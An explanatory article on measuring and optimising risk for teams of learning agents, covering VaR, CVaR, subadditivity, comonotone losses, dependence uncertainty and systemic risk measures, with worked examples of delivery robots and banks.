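# Risk-sensitive objectives for teams of agents when team risk is not the sum of individual risks

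## What is a team's risk, and how is it measured?

In a multi-agent system, several robots or programs act in the same environment, and the result depends on all of them. Suppose a hospital uses two robots to deliver medicine to a ward, each robot breaks down on 4% of days, and the ward runs out of medicine only if both break down on the same day. The ward could run out on anywhere from 0% to 4% of days, depending on how often the breakdowns coincide, and we can't tell how often that is from either robot's record alone. So robots that are cautious individually may or may not be cautious as a team. The same problem arises with software agents, where a second agent that reviews the first one's code adds little safety if both miss the same bugs.

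Researchers in risk-sensitive multi-agent learning try to train teams of agents to avoid their worst outcomes. They take their measures of risk mostly from finance and their training methods from reinforcement learning.

### Returns, losses and averages

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) so as to collect more reward. The total over one run is the return,

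$$Z = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The same policy produces different returns on different runs, because the environment is partly random. The return therefore has a distribution: a range of possible values, each with its probability. Standard reinforcement learning maximises the mean of that distribution. According to a review by Ghaemi, Jamshidi and colleagues (2024), *Risk Sensitivity in Markov Games and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, this has been the traditional objective for groups of agents too.

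Finance usually works with losses rather than returns. The loss is the negative of the return, $L = -Z$, so a low return is a high loss. From here on, VaR and CVaR, the two risk measures defined below, apply to the loss, and a higher value is worse.

Average loss doesn't show whether losses are rare and large or frequent and small. A robot that crashes on 4% of its runs, losing 100 each time, and loses nothing on the others has an average loss of 4, and so does a robot that loses 4 on every run. A learner that optimizes only the average ranks the two robots equally. If the first robot also gained 5 on every run, say by driving faster, the learner would rank it higher despite its crashes.

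### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Both measures start from the quantile function of the loss. For each fraction $u$ between 0 and 1, $q_L(u)$ is the loss below which that fraction of runs falls (formally, the smallest $\ell$ with $P(L \le \ell) \ge u$). Now choose a worst fraction of cases, $\alpha$, for example 5%. Value at risk (VaR) is the loss at the edge of that worst fraction:

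$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(L) = q_L(1-\alpha).$$

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also known as expected shortfall, is the average loss inside it:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} q_L(u)\,du.$$

VaR is the minimum loss in the worst cases, and CVaR is the expected loss in those cases (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001, *Expected Shortfall*).

Take the robot that loses 100 with probability 4%, and set $\alpha$ at 5%. Out of 100 typical runs, the worst five consist of four crashes and one run without any loss. The smallest loss among the five is 0, so the VaR is 0. Their average is 400/5, so the CVaR is 80. A few variations show how the measures behave:

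| Agent | Mean loss | VaR at 5% | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses 4 every time | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Loses 100 with probability 4% | 4 | 0 | 80 |
| Loses 1,000,000 with probability 4% | 40,000 | 0 | 800,000 |
| Loses 100 with probability 6% | 6 | 100 | 100 |

By VaR, the steady robot in the top row is riskier than the one that might lose a million. VaR does not depend on how bad the cases beyond the threshold are, and *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) lists this among the standard criticisms. VaR also jumps from 0 to 100 when the probability of a crash passes 5%, while CVaR rises smoothly up to that point.

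Many papers, including the review by Ghaemi and colleagues, write CVaR as the mean loss given that the loss is at or above VaR. This is correct when losses vary continuously, but Acerbi and Tasche (2002) warn in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* that it can fail when losses come in jumps. For the robot in the second row, VaR is 0 and every run has a loss of at least 0, so this formula gives the average over all runs, which is 4, instead of the correct CVaR of 80. The error matters in practice because agents' failures are often all-or-nothing.

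CVaR notation is also confusing because some authors name the measure after the worst fraction of outcomes and others after the rest, so a "5% CVaR" and a "95% CVaR" are usually the same number. If $\alpha$ is the worst fraction, CVaR equals the mean at $\alpha$ = 100% and approaches the worst possible loss as $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero.

CVaR became practical to optimise through a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, proved for losses without jumps:

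$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \min_c \left\{ c + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-c,\,0)\big] \right\}.$$

It also gives the right answer for the robot, because $c = 0$ yields 80 and any other value of $c$ yields more. It is useful because nobody has to find the VaR beforehand. A program can replace the expectation with an average over simulated runs and search for the best $c$ and the best decision at the same time. The minimising $c$ then gives the VaR.

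### Putting risk into the objective

CVaR belongs to a larger family, the distortion risk measures, which average the quantiles of an outcome with unequal weights. Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, brought the whole family into deep reinforcement learning. Write $F_Z^{-1}(\tau)$ for the quantile function of the return. The risk-adjusted value of an action is then

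$$\int_0^1 w(\tau)\, F_Z^{-1}(\tau)\, d\tau,$$

where the weights $w(\tau)$ are never negative and integrate to 1. Equal weights give back the mean. Weights of $1/\alpha$ on the quantiles below $\alpha$, and zero elsewhere, give the average of the worst returns, which is the CVaR of the loss with its sign reversed. Other choices lean towards the bad outcomes more gently, or even towards the good ones, which makes a risk-seeking agent.

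A risk-sensitive objective maximises a quantity of this kind instead of the mean return. Ghaemi and colleagues also describe a less direct method, which keeps the mean as the objective but requires the risk to stay below some limit. In practice researchers usually turn that constraint into a penalty, which makes the two methods similar. The literature on groups of agents is still small. Reviewers who searched it in May 2024 found 59 papers that met their criteria.

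### Learning the whole distribution

To minimise CVaR, a learner needs to know the bad end of the return distribution, which an estimate of the mean does not provide. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) does this with a neural network that outputs $N$ numbers for each action in each situation. Each number represents an equal share of the possible runs, and together they approximate the quantile function.

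The network learns these numbers by quantile regression. Let $\theta$ be the current estimate of the quantile at $\tau$, and let $z$ be a sampled return. The penalty for the error is

$$\rho_\tau(z-\theta) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(z-\theta) & \text{if the estimate is too low,}\\ (1-\tau)\,(\theta-z) & \text{if the estimate is too high.}\end{cases}$$

For $\tau$ = 0.05, the loss is 0.95 when the estimate is one unit too high and only 0.05 when it is one unit too low. Training therefore moves the estimate down until about 5% of the sampled returns lie below it. At that point overestimates and underestimates balance, since 5% of the returns with weight 0.95 count as much as 95% with weight 0.05. At $\tau$ = 0.5 the weights are equal, so the estimate settles on the median.

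The agent can get samples of the return before a run ends. It adds the reward it has just received to its discounted estimates for the next situation, and treats the sums as samples. This works because the return from now on has the same distribution as the next reward plus the discounted return from the next situation.

The network's estimate of the risk from rare disasters depends on how finely it divides the distribution. Dabney and colleagues place the $N$ estimates at the midpoints of $N$ equal slices. With ten slices, the lowest midpoint is the 5% quantile. For the robot that crashes on 4% of its runs, the return at that point is 0, so even a perfectly trained network would not represent the crash. With 20 slices, the lowest midpoint is the 2.5% quantile, where the return is −100, and the estimated CVaR is 100. Getting the correct value of 80 takes about 100 slices.

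The implicit quantile network in the 2018 paper takes $\tau$ as an input and returns the matching quantile, so it doesn't need fixed slices. To estimate CVaR, a program gives the network random values of $\tau$ from the worst fraction only and averages the quantiles it returns. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this with the upper end of a cost distribution. The network still needs enough examples of the disaster to learn that part of the distribution.

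An agent that learns the distribution of returns becomes cautious only if it also ranks actions by a risk measure or trains with a penalty for risk. The 2017 algorithm did neither. It chose every action by its mean return, and its median score on a suite of Atari games was 33% higher than that of the previous leading distributional method. *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control* (Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues, 2025) added a CVaR penalty to quantile regression for a simulated mobile robot that had to reach a goal past obstacles. The robot reached the goal more often and collided less than risk-neutral versions did.

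A learned return distribution describes randomness in the environment but not the learner's own ignorance. If a robot never encountered a wet floor in training, even the low quantiles of its learned distribution will not account for the risk of slipping on one.

### Several agents, one reward

The standard model of cooperative learning is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, described in Amato's *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024). All agents choose their actions simultaneously. The combination, called the joint action, determines how the environment changes and the single reward that the whole team shares. Each agent then gets its own partial observation and must choose its next action using only its own history of observations and actions. In the hospital, a robot sees the corridor in front of it but perhaps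 not the other robot's battery level, and the shared reward depends on whether the ward got its medicine.

Such problems are much harder than those with one well-informed agent. By Amato's rough count, an agent with two actions and two possible observations has $2^{2^H}$ policies over $H$ steps. That is 256 for three steps and more than four billion for five. A team has to find a good combination of its agents' policies.

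Most methods therefore use centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, typically in a simulator, the learning program may use any information, including the full state of the environment and every agent's observations and policy. After training, each agent chooses actions using only its own history. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the dominant approach to cooperative learning and describes it as a design principle, since very different algorithms follow it. Amato knows of no formal definition. Some of the algorithms train a central critic, a network that evaluates joint actions during training and is not used afterwards. Others learn a factorisation, which builds the team's value from one part per agent. This is difficult for VaR and CVaR because, as *Cooperative Energy Scheduling of Multi-Microgrids Based on Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025)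 notes, they are not additive.

The central phase is useful for measuring risk because a program that monitors both robots can record how often they fail together, which a robot alone in a corridor cannot determine.

### One agent's risk and the team's risk

Suppose the members of a team have losses $L_1, \dots, L_n$. The stand-alone risk of agent $i$ is $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L_i)$, which ignores the other agents' losses. Team risk is $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(g(L_1, \dots, L_n)\big)$, where the aggregation function $g$ combines the separate losses into a single team loss. If two robots carry unrelated parcels, $g$ may be a sum. For the hospital, $g$ is closer to a threshold, because the ward suffers only when both deliveries fail.

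Researchers have optimised both kinds, and the formulas look deceptively alike. *Distributed risk-averse optimization via CVaR* (2026) minimises the average of the agents' own CVaRs. Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Aware Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, minimise the CVaR of the average cost:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L_i) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i\Big).$$

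If the same failures instead happen to all agents on the same day, each agent's own distribution is unchanged, so the average of the CVaRs stays the same, but the CVaR of the average can rise. An objective built only from stand-alone risks therefore gives the learner no reason to keep failures from happening at the same time.

A team can measure its risk without any one agent seeing everything. In the method of Al Maruf and colleagues, each agent observes only its own cost, and neighbours in a communication network exchange value estimates until they agree. In a Dec-POMDP with a single shared reward, however, agents have no costs of their own, so stand-alone risk has no obvious meaning. The parts of a factorised team value are a poor substitute. Sun, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Unified Framework for Factorizing Distributional Value Functions for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*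 that these parts do not estimate expected returns on their own, because there are no individual rewards to estimate. To compare a robot's own risk with the team's, the hospital would have to record a separate loss for each robot, such as its repair bill.

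## Why is the team's risk not the sum of its members' risks?

Suppose the hospital does record a separate loss for each robot, and the team's loss is the two added together. The average team loss is then the sum of the robots' average losses, however their failures are connected:

$$\mathbb{E}[L_1 + L_2] = \mathbb{E}[L_1] + \mathbb{E}[L_2].$$

VaR and CVaR have no such rule. They depend on the team's worst runs, and which runs are worst depends on which values of the two losses occur in the same run.

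If a team has two copies of the robot that loses 100 on 4% of runs, and $\alpha$ stays at 5%, each robot has a VaR of 0 and a CVaR of 80, as before. Their failures might never happen on the same run, for instance because only one robot is out at a time. They might be independent, or they might always happen together because both robots rely on the same faulty map.

| How the failures occur | Runs on which both fail | Mean team loss | Team VaR at 5% | Team CVaR at 5% |
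|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never together | 0% | 8 | 100 | 100 |
| Independently | 0.16% | 8 | 100 | 103.2 |
| Always together | 4% | 8 | 0 | 160 |

In the independent case, both robots fail on 4% × 4% = 0.16% of runs, and exactly one fails on 7.68%. The worst 5% of runs therefore contain all the double failures and enough single failures to make up the rest:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{5\%} = \frac{0.16 \times 200 + 4.84 \times 100}{5} = 103.2.$$

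If the failures never overlap, 8% of runs have a loss of 100, so the worst 5% average 100. If they always overlap, 4% of runs have a loss of 200 and the rest have none, so the worst 5% average 160.

The team's CVaR can range from 100, when the failures are spread out, to 160, when they coincide, without any change in either robot's own record. VaR moves the wrong way, falling from 100 to 0, because 96% of runs are free of loss when the failures coincide. A learner that minimised the team's VaR could therefore make the robots fail together.

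### Coherent risk measures

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have, and called a measure coherent if it has all of them. For a measure $\rho$ applied to losses, they are:

- Monotonicity: if $L_1 \le L_2$ on every run, then $\rho(L_1) \le \rho(L_2)$.
- Translation invariance: $\rho(L + a) = \rho(L) + a$ for any fixed amount $a$. A fee of 10 on every run raises the risk by 10.
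- Positive homogeneity: $\rho(hL) = h\,\rho(L)$ for any $h \ge 0$. Counting losses in cents instead of dollars multiplies the risk by 100.
- Subadditivity: $\rho(L_1 + L_2) \le \rho(L_1) + \rho(L_2)$.

Subadditivity is the important property for teams because it means that limiting each member's risk also limits the team's risk. If two agents each keep their risk at or below 80, and the team's loss is the sum of their losses, then the team's risk is at most 160.

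VaR has the first three properties but lacks subadditivity, as Tasche (2002) explains in *Expected Shortfall and Beyond*. In the robot example, two robots that each have a VaR of 0 can produce a team VaR of 100. Acerbi and Tasche use the same construction with two risky bonds that never default in the same scenario. Heath, in a talk also called *Coherent Measures of Risk*, concluded that VaR can discourage diversification and does not let a firm allocate risk limits among its activities. Similarly, a hospital that required a VaR of 0 from every robot would have no guarantee about the fleet's VaR.

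One might suspect that the trouble comes from all-or-nothing losses. It doesn't. Tasche gives an example with two independent losses that vary continuously, each exceeding $\ell$ with probability $1/(\ell+2)$. At the worst 1%, each has a VaR of 98, so the sum is 196, but the VaR of the combined loss is about 203. (These losses have such heavy tails that their mean is infinite, so CVaR is infinite too and is no help here.)

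Hofert, Memartoluie and colleagues (2018) state in *Improved Algorithms for Computing Worst Value-at-Risk* that VaR is subadditive when the losses jointly follow an elliptical distribution, such as the multivariate normal. Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori (2001) complain in *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* that textbooks often mislead readers into thinking VaR is always subadditive by illustrating it with normal distributions. The losses of agents that usually succeed but occasionally fail badly are far from normally distributed.

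### Why CVaR is subadditive

CVaR at 5% is the highest average loss that anyone can get by selecting 5% of the runs. Now select the team's worst 5%. The team's average loss over these runs is robot 1's average over them plus robot 2's average over them. But robot 1's average over these runs can't be higher than its average over its own worst 5%, since that selection makes its average as high as possible. The same holds for robot 2. Therefore

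$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L_1+L_2) \le \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L_1) + \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L_2).$$

In the independent team, for example, if we split the single failures evenly between the two robots, each robot fails in about 51.6% of the team's worst 5% of runs, or 2.58% of all runs. Its average loss over those worst runs is 51.6, well below its own CVaR of 80. The two robots' average losses add up to the 103.2 in the table.

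Acerbi and Tasche give essentially this proof, but they also handle ties. When many runs have the same loss, the worst 5% may need only some of them, so they count tied runs fractionally until the selection has a weight of exactly 5%. The popular shortcut of averaging all losses at or above VaR omits this step and is not subadditive. For robots that never fail together, the shortcut gives 4 for each robot and 100 for the team.

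The proof requires the losses to have finite averages but assumes nothing else about their distributions or how they are related. In *Seven Proofs for the Subadditivity of Expected Shortfall*, Embrechts and Wang (2015) call subadditivity the key property that distinguishes CVaR from VaR. CVaR is also a natural replacement for VaR because, according to Tasche, it is the smallest coherent measure that depends only on the loss distribution and never falls below VaR.

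### Losses that rise and fall together

Two losses are comonotone if both are non-decreasing functions of the same underlying quantity. Suppose, for instance, that both robots' losses depend only on the length of a network outage, and that a longer outage never makes either loss smaller. Then the runs that are worst for one robot are also worst for the other, and the quantiles add:

$$q_{L_1+L_2}(u) = q_{L_1}(u) + q_{L_2}(u) \quad \text{for every } u.$$

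CVaR is an average of quantiles, so it also adds exactly when the members' failures always coincide. The team's CVaR is then 80 + 80 = 160, and its VaR is 0 + 0 = 0.

*What is the best risk measure in practice?* treats additivity for comonotone losses as a complement to subadditivity. Tasche explains that subadditivity makes the sum of the members' CVaRs an upper bound on the team's CVaR, and that comonotone losses reach this bound, so no smaller bound holds for every form of dependence. The sum of the members' VaRs equals the team's VaR when losses are comonotone but is too low for some other forms of dependence, so it is not an upper bound.

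A team can reach the bound without being fully comonotone. Wang and Zitikis (2019) prove in *Weak comonotonicity* that, for two losses that vary continuously, the team's CVaR is at its maximum exactly when both losses have their worst fraction $\alpha$ on the same runs. The order within those runs doesn't matter, nor does anything that happens outside them. Something similar holds for the robots. Suppose they fail together on 3% of runs and each fails alone on another 1%. The worst 5% of runs then have an average loss of (3 × 200 + 2 × 100)/5 = 160. Once three quarters of each robot's failures coincide with the other's, more overlap doesn't raise the CVaR.

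These two properties also restrict the distortion risk measures, which average quantiles with unequal weights. Tasche proves that a measure that depends only on the loss distribution is coherent and additive for comonotone losses only if its weights never decrease as losses get worse. CVaR meets this condition, but VaR doesn't, because it puts all its weight on one quantile and none on the worse ones. Weightings that make an agent risk-seeking also fail the condition, so the sum of the members' values under such a weighting is not a safe bound for the team.

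### When can team risk exceed the sum?

When a team's loss is the sum of its members' losses, the team's CVaR cannot exceed the sum of their CVaRs. It equals that sum when the members' worst losses happen together, and it can be lower when they don't.

By subadditivity and homogeneity, the average of the agents' own CVaRs is at least the CVaR of their average loss, so a learner that minimises the average CVaR is minimising an upper bound on the team's risk. It can still make the wrong choice. Suppose that under one pair of policies each robot fails on 4% of runs, always together, and under another pair each fails on 4.5% of runs, independently. The sums of the stand-alone CVaRs are 160 and 180, so the learner picks the first pair, even though the second has the lower team CVaR, at about 104 compared with 160.

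Team risk can exceed the sum of the members' risks if we measure it with value at risk (VaR), if the team's loss is not simply the sum of the members' losses, or if working together changes the members' own losses.

Suppose a team, like the hospital's, suffers a loss only when both robots fail, and that loss is 1,000. If the failures are independent, the loss occurs on 0.16% of runs and the CVaR is 0.16 × 1,000/5 = 32. If they always coincide, it occurs on 4% of runs and the CVaR is 800. The sum of the stand-alone CVaRs is 160 in both cases, which is five times the team's CVaR in the first case and a fifth of it in the second. The team's CVaR exceeds 160 once both robots fail on more than 0.8% of runs, which is five times the independent rate but only a fifth of each robot's failure rate. Even the team's mean loss can't be calculated from the robots' separate records, since it is 1.6 if the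 failures are independent and 40 if they always coincide.

This team's CVaR cannot exceed 800, however the robots' failures depend on each other. *The upper copula capacity* (Côté and Wang, 2026) shows that the highest possible probability of several events all happening is the smallest of their individual probabilities. If we replaced one robot with one that failed on only 1% of runs, both could fail together on at most 1% of runs, and the worst possible CVaR would fall to 200.

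Failing together can also lower the team's risk. If the team lost 1,000 whenever at least one robot failed, failures that never overlapped would affect 8% of runs and give a CVaR of 1,000. Failures that always overlapped would affect 4% of runs and give a CVaR of 800. Whether a team should avoid failing together depends on its aggregation function, which is partly a design choice.

Interaction can push a team's CVaR above the sum of its members' separately measured CVaRs, even when the team's loss is the sum of their losses. Suppose each of two robots has a CVaR of 80 when it drives alone. When both drive in the same corridor, they collide on 6% of runs, and each collision gives each robot a loss of 100. The worst 5% of runs can then consist entirely of collisions, so the team's CVaR is 200, above the separate tests' total of 160. Subadditivity still holds for the robots' losses in the team,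 because each robot's own CVaR there is 100. The total of 160 was too low because it came from tests in which the other robot was absent.

### What if nobody knows how the failures are connected?

CVaR depends only on the distribution of the team's loss, so an analyst can estimate it from many team runs without modeling the connections between members. For rare failures, though, there may be few or no relevant runs. The analyst may know each member's loss distribution fairly well but almost nothing about how the losses occur together.

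The worst-case CVaR of a sum is then easy to find, because it is the sum of the members' CVaRs. The worst-case VaR is much harder to find. VaR is highest when every run in the worst fraction has a substantial loss. For two agents, this happens when one agent's most severe losses coincide with the other's milder ones within their bad runs, as Chen, Lin and Wang (2021) describe in *Risk Aggregation under Dependence Uncertainty and an Order Constraint*. For more than two agents, exact answers exist only in special cases, and Côté and Wang still called the question difficult in November 2026.

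Hofert and colleagues give a crude bound that works for any number of agents $n$:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n L_i\Big) \le n \max_i \mathrm{VaR}_{\alpha/n}(L_i).$$

Let $m$ be the maximum on the right. If the team loses more than $nm$, at least one agent must lose more than $m$. Each agent does so with probability at most $\alpha/n$, so the chance that any of them does is at most $\alpha$. For the two robots, $\alpha/n$ is 2.5%, each robot's VaR at that level is 100, and the bound is 200, but their team VaR can only be 0 or 100. Chen and colleagues note that bounds based only on individual distributions are generally wide. They narrow the bounds by assuming that one loss never exceeds the other, but concede that this assumption can be strong and hard to verify.

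Analysts often also know the correlation between losses, but even a low correlation can do little to limit the total risk, as De Vecchi, Nendel and Streicher (2024) show in *Upper Comonotonicity and Risk Aggregation under Dependence Uncertainty*. They consider a bank with 1,000 borrowers. Each has a 1% chance of defaulting within a year, and each default costs 1. The correlation between any two borrowers' defaults is at most 0.1. The bank measures its VaR at the worst 0.1%, which corresponds to a one-in-a-thousand-years loss.

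The following pattern satisfies all these conditions. In 99.9% of years, borrowers default independently, each with a probability of about 0.9%. In the remaining 0.1%, everyone defaults. Each borrower's overall probability of default is still 1%, and the correlation between any two is just under 0.1. The VaR is 20 if we consider only the ordinary years, but 1,000 if we include the years when everyone defaults.

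The factor of 50 is the most that this cap on correlation could conceal, not an estimate for any real bank. It is also relative to years in which defaults are independent, not to the sum of the members' risks. Each borrower's CVaR at the worst 0.1% is 1, so the sum is 1,000, and a bank that added up the CVaRs would have had the right worst case.

The result is sensitive to the cap. If the correlation were capped at 0.05, universal default could occur under this pattern in only about one year in 2,000. That is too rare to determine the VaR at 0.1%, which would drop back to roughly 20. The CVaR would still be above 500, because such years would make up about half of the worst 0.1%.

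### Why a low correlation doesn't rule out joint extremes

A correlation coefficient summarises how two losses vary together across all runs. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if one is an increasing linear function of the other. The coefficient can be low even if the losses are linked on the rare bad runs, because they are unrelated on almost all the others.

De Vecchi and colleagues prove this in general. For any individual loss distributions and any positive cap on the correlation, some joint distribution within that cap makes the losses independent up to a threshold and perfectly dependent beyond it. A lower cap only makes the region of perfect dependence rarer. Far enough into the tail, the team's VaR and CVaR equal those of comonotone losses. This holds for sums and for almost any other aggregation function under which a member's higher loss never lowers the team's loss.

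Their formulas show how low the coefficients can be. The table assumes two losses that are linked only in the stated worst fraction of runs. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation depends on the distribution of the losses, which here is exponential. Spearman's rho is the correlation between the ranks of the losses. Kendall's tau is the chance that two randomly chosen runs are in the same order by loss for both agents, minus the chance that they are in opposite orders.

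| Worst fraction in which losses are tied | Pearson correlation | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

In the top row, the team's CVaR at 5% already equals the sum of its members' CVaRs, although one would normally infer from a rank correlation of 0.14 that the agents are only weakly related.

For two agents with all-or-nothing failures and known failure rates, the correlation determines how often both fail, and even a small correlation can make joint failure much more common. If each robot fails on 4% of runs and the correlation is $r$, the fraction of runs on which both fail is $0.0016 + 0.0384\,r$. A correlation of 0.1 gives 0.54%, more than three times the independent rate. For the team that loses 1,000 when both fail, this raises the CVaR from 32 to about 109. With three or more agents,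 the correlations between pairs no longer determine how often all of them fail at once.

This matters for interpreting measured correlations between AI models and for testing. De Vecchi and colleagues point out that banks usually have only a few decades of default records. In their example, there is a 97% chance that 30 years of data would contain no year of universal default, in which case the defaults would look independent. Agents can complete many more runs than a bank has years of data, but even 1,000 test runs would have a 37% chance of missing a joint failure that occurs on 0.1% of runs.

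## How can an objective charge each agent for the team's risk?

Suppose the hospital now has three delivery robots, A, B and C, and the team's loss on each run is the sum of theirs. Each robot fails on 4% of runs and loses 100 when it does, so its own CVaR over the worst 5% of runs is 80. Robots on the same route always fail together, because whatever blocks the route stops all of them, while robots on different routes fail independently. The hospital could cap each robot's CVaR, the sum of the three CVaRs, or the CVaR of the team's loss.

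| Routes | Highest stand-alone CVaR | Sum of stand-alone CVaRs | CVaR of the total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three share a route | 80 | 240 | 240 |
| A and B share, C is separate | 80 | 240 | 183.2 |
| Three separate routes | 80 | 240 | 109.5 |

Only the third objective rewards the hospital for spreading the robots out. The other two are still useful because a cap on each robot prevents the hospital from putting all the risk on one robot, and a cap on the sum needs no data about joint failures.

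### Aggregate first, then measure

The third objective is a systemic risk measure, which assigns one number to the risk of a whole system. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Systemic Risk*, Chen, Iyengar and Moallemi (2013) asked what properties such a measure should have. They wrote about financial firms, but Moallemi says in Columbia Business School's *Unraveling Systemic Risk* that the framework works for any system where the agents' collective behaviour matters.

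Several of the conditions resemble those for coherent measures, including monotonicity, positive homogeneity and a form of convexity (the risk of a blend of two systems is at most the weighted average of their risks). The new condition, preference consistency, relies on ranking lists of members' losses by how bad each would be if it occurred on every run. If system X has a worse list than system Y on every run, the measure must not rate X as less risky than Y.

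Both stand-alone objectives violate this condition. Suppose two robots each fail on 4% of runs, never together. In a second pair, one robot fails on all of those 8% of runs and the other never fails. Both pairs lose 100 on the same runs, so the CVaR of the total is 100 for both. But the sum of the stand-alone CVaRs is 160 for the first pair and 100 for the second, which makes the second pair look safer. The highest stand-alone CVaR is 80 for the first pair and 100 for the second, so by that measure the first pair is safer.

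Chen and colleagues prove that a measure satisfies their conditions exactly when it has the form

$$\rho(L_1,\dots,L_n) = \rho_0\big(g(L_1,\dots,L_n)\big),$$

where $g$ is an aggregation function and $\rho_0$ is a risk measure for a single loss, such as CVaR. To find $g$ for a list of losses, they take the risk of a system that suffers that list on every run. By preference consistency, two systems with the same value of $g$ on every run have the same risk, so the risk depends only on those values. A designer can therefore make two separate choices: $g$ says how bad each combination of losses is, and $\rho_0$ says how much weight the rare bad runs get.

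### What the aggregation function assumes

A sum lets one member's gains cancel another's losses. Biagini, Fouque and colleagues (2015), in *A Unified Approach to Systemic Risk Measures via Acceptance Sets*, consider this reasonable for a portfolio manager but not for a banking system, where banks rarely cover each other's losses. They add that if a sum were the right rule, regulating each bank separately with a coherent risk measure would be prudent enough, because such measures are subadditive. Hoffmann, Meyer-Brandis and Svindland (2018) point out in *Risk-Consistent Conditional Systemic Risk Measures* that a sum also leaves out contagion, where one member's loss causes others.

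Adding up only the losses, $\sum_i \max(L_i, 0)$, removes the cancellation. Both rules still treat one loss of 100 and ten losses of 10 as equally bad. *Scalar systemic risk measures and Aumann-Shapley allocations* (Overbeck and Schindler, 2021) lists a rule that gives large losses more weight, $\sum_i \max(L_i - b, 0)$, which counts only the part of each loss above a threshold $b$. With $b = 10$, the ten small losses count as 0 and the large one as 90. This rule falls outside the original axioms because it isn't positively homogeneous: doubling every loss more than doubles the result. Chen and colleagues note that a similar decomposition holds without positive homogeneity.

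The hospital's earlier rule, a loss of 1,000 only when both deliveries fail, is a threshold on the number of failures. Ten times the smaller of the two losses reproduces it. This function is not convex, because losses of (100, 0) and (0, 100) each give a team loss of 0, while their average, (50, 50), gives 500. Hoffmann and colleagues allow such rules because they require only that $g$ be continuous and never decrease when a loss rises. But when such a rule pushes the team's risk above the sum of its members' risks, any division of the team's risk must charge at least one member more than its stand-alone risk.

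A network clearing rule calculates how far a loss spreads. In the version by Chen and colleagues, a firm with a loss can pay its creditors less, which passes the loss on, or it can receive outside money at a cost of $\gamma > 1$ per unit. Let $x_i$ be firm $i$'s initial loss, $y_i$ the cut in its payments, $b_i$ the outside money it receives and $\pi_{ji}$ the share of firm $j$'s debts that it owes to firm $i$. Then

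$$g(x) = \min_{y,\,b \,\ge\, 0} \Big\{ \sum_i y_i + \gamma \sum_i b_i \Big\} \quad\text{subject to}\quad b_i + y_i \ge x_i + \sum_j \pi_{ji}\, y_j .$$

Suppose firm 1 loses 10 and owes all its debts to firm 2, which owes all its debts to outsiders. If firm 1 pays 10 less, firm 2 must also pay 10 less, and the shortfalls add up to 20. Rescuing firm 1 instead costs $10\gamma$, which is less than 20 if $\gamma$ is below 2. A similar rule could describe robots whose delays hold up other robots.

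This version lets firms cut their payments by more than they owe, which Hoffmann and colleagues call unrealistic. Chen and colleagues left out a cap at the amount owed because it would break positive homogeneity.

### Reserves before or after aggregation

Regulators often express risk as the reserve that would make a system acceptable. They can add the reserve to the calculation after the losses have been combined, or give each member its own reserve beforehand:

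$$\min\big\{m : \rho_0(g(L) - m) \le 0\big\} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \min\Big\{\sum_i m_i : \rho_0\big(g(L_1 - m_1, \dots, L_n - m_n)\big) \le 0\Big\}.$$

In the two-firm example with $\gamma$ above 2, the first amount is 20 and the second is 10, because giving 10 to firm 1 in advance stops the loss from spreading. Ararat and Rudloff (2019), in *Dual representations for systemic risk measures*, interpret the first as the cost of a bailout after the damage has reached society. They consider the second more useful for regulation, since a regulator can require each bank to hold its $m_i$.

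Reserves held by individual members can be wasteful when nobody knows who will need them. If exactly one of two robots needs a spare battery each day, giving each robot a spare takes two batteries, but one shared spare is enough if it can reach either robot in time. Biagini and colleagues therefore add a third option, in which the total reserve is fixed in advance but its distribution depends on what happens, as with a lender of last resort. If reserves can move without restriction, even out of members that are doing well, the natural aggregation function is the sum, so a team that can't pool its resources needs another rule.

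Overbeck and Schindler show that most relevant measures that add reserves first can be rewritten as aggregate-first measures with a different $g$ and $\rho_0$, so the distinction between the two matters less mathematically than it seems to.

### Dividing the team's CVaR

Once the hospital has a number for the team's risk, it can divide that number among the robots. In one case, A and B share a route and C has its own.

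| Robots that fail | Share of all runs | Team loss | Part that falls in the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.16% | 300 | 0.16% |
| A and B | 3.84% | 200 | 3.84% |
| C only | 3.84% | 100 | 1.00% |
| None | 92.16% | 0 | 0% |

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{5\%} = \frac{0.16 \times 300 + 3.84 \times 200 + 1 \times 100}{5} = 183.2$$

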